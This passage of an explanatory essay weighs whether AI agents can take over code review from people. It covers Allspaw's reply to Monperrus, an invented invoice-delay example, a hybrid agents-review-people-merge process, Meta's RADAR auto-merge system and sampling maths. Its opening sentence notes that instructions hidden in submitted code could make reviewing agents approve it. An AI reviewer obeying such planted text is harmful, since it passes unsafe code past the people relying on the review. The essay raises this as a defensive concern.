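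Someone could also hide an instruction in the code to make the reviewing agents approve it. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem, which is a good reason for projects that accept code from strangers to keep a person involved.

### When confusion is the finding

John Allspaw, of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, published a reply in August, *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection* (Allspaw, 2026). He accuses Monperrus of the "substitution myth", the mistake of dividing a person's work into separate functions, showing that a machine can perform each one, and concluding that the person is redundant. He thinks people contribute most by combining these functions and adapting when something unexpected happens.

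His best example is a reviewer who says, "I don't understand this." The reviewer's confusion shows that the code is too complex, the abstraction is wrong or the purpose is unclear. A model will process the code whether or not people can understand it, so it can't give the team this signal. A team could train an agent to predict which code will confuse people, but someone would still have to check its predictions against real readers.

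Allspaw adds that reviewers question whether a change should exist, for example because it treats a symptom and leaves the cause. They notice what is absent, such as error handling that should have changed along with an interface. They look harder at a newcomer's first change to the payments code than at a veteran's routine tidying. They also know things that aren't in the repository, such as last Tuesday's incident or a new instruction from the legal department. Discussing a change may also alter how both the reviewer and the author understand it, and an agent's written summary can't replace that.

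Some of these advantages are less secure than others, since a company can give an agent its incident reports and the author's history. Allspaw links to a benchmark to support his claim that models are poor at noticing what is missing, but such results need rechecking with each generation of models. Unwritten knowledge is harder to supply, and Monperrus partly agrees, since he leaves changes that depend on it to people.

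The review conversations support Allspaw's view of what people do differently. When reviewing other people's code, human reviewers opened 31% of their conversations with a question to help them understand it, such as why the author was removing something. These questions led to more discussion than any other kind of comment. Over 95% of agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects, and at least 85% of the conversations that agents started ended after their first comment.

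But Allspaw describes review at its best. At the company with the doubling target, people eventually commented on only about a fifth of pull requests. A reviewer who is confused but approves anyway also gives the team no signal. So the two authors may be describing different reviewers, and a company should find out which kind it has before deciding who is right.

### Where they disagree

In this invented example, customers complain that a shop's invoices arrive an hour after they order. An agent changes the code to send each invoice immediately. The tests pass, and two AI reviewers approve the change. A colleague who reads it asks why the invoices were ever delayed. The shop waited because customers can cancel within the hour, and the finance team has to correct every invoice for a cancelled order by hand.

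Allspaw thinks questions like this are much of the point of review. Monperrus could reply that an agent might have found the reason for the delay in the change history within seconds, which would be true if somebody had written it down.

The underlying disagreement is about whether people need to understand the code at all. Confusing code would hardly matter if agents did all the maintenance and always succeeded, but Monperrus's own plan relies on people to judge the riskiest changes and to take over when agents are unsure. They can do this only if they know the system, and they now learn much of it by reviewing routine changes. He admits that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead. Those could work, but they would use up some of the time saved.

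They also differ on whether tests can replace reading the code. A test that orders something, cancels it and checks that no invoice goes out would catch the fault in the example every time, while a human reader might miss it. But somebody has to think of that test, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests from the customers' complaint will probably leave it out, because the complaint doesn't mention cancellations. A person reading the change might notice the requirement even though nobody specified it.

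Tests are therefore a good substitute for reading when the behaviour is supposed to stay the same, as when someone tidies up old code that already has thorough tests. Monperrus counts such work as routine, but he also includes small new features and bug fixes like the invoice change, which are supposed to change the behaviour. His routine category looks too broad, even if agents are very good at checking code against its tests.

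The remaining disagreement is about who answers for a failure. Monperrus treats a named human mainly as a requirement for regulated code, and would govern agent review like any other automatic check. Allspaw thinks that knowing you are responsible for an approval changes how you read the code. Engineers say they feel answerable for what they approve, but there is less evidence that this makes them more careful. In the example, if no person had approved the change, the shop could still question whoever set the agent's task or the merging rule, but that person might not know the code.

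### Agents review, people merge

A middle position leaves most of the reviewing to agents and the decision to merge to a person. Kamalı and colleagues sketch agentic review that takes account of risk and keeps a human in the loop. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a person should have the last word before a merge, especially where agents have been active in the review. A simple version has four stages:

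1. Automated tests and style checks run, and the author or the author's agent fixes whatever fails.
2. An agent built on a different model from the author's reviews the change.
3. Software estimates how risky the change is, based on what it touches and what has gone wrong there before.
4. A named person reads the change, in more depth if the risk is high, asks questions, and merges or rejects it.

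This would have given someone a chance to ask about the invoices. But the last stage requires reviewers' time, which is already scarce. If agents triple the number of changes and a person must merge each one, many merges will become silent approvals. The record would then name a person who may understand little of the change. A company that wants people to make real merge decisions has to limit the number of changes, make more time for review, or let some changes through without a person.

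Meta lets some code changes through without human review. Its RADAR system scores each change by how likely it is to cause a production incident. A language model then reads the change and can accept it only if the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code. The system excludes some sensitive code. For changes that people write, only the 5% with the lowest risk scores qualify by default. The limit can be 50% for AI tools with a good record, but their changes wait for a set period before taking effect, during which a person can reject them.

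By May 2026, RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These figures are reassuring about the system's overall safety, but they don't show that it reviews better than people, because Meta gave it the safest changes. The paper illustrates the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, unflagged changes would cause incidents at about a fourteenth of the rate of flagged ones, whoever reviewed them.

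The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a time can't fall by more than 100%. The 35% reduction in median review time is more believable, but it too compares easier changes with harder ones.

Meta could learn more by having people review a random sample of the changes that RADAR is ready to merge before they are merged. Lawyers similarly read a sample of the documents that their software rejected. The reviewers should form their own view before seeing the AI's comments, which might narrow what they look at.

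A small sample can miss serious faults. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month without human review, and 2% of them have a serious fault. If people read 50 of the 1,000 changes at random each month, there is about a 36% chance that the first month's sample contains no faulty change. If they also overlook half the faults, the chance that they report none that month rises to about 60%. After six months, when they have read 300 changes, the chance that they have reported none falls to about 5%. A team should therefore collect results for several months before it raises the risk limit. It should also ask the people who read the sample to record what confused them as well as what was wrong.
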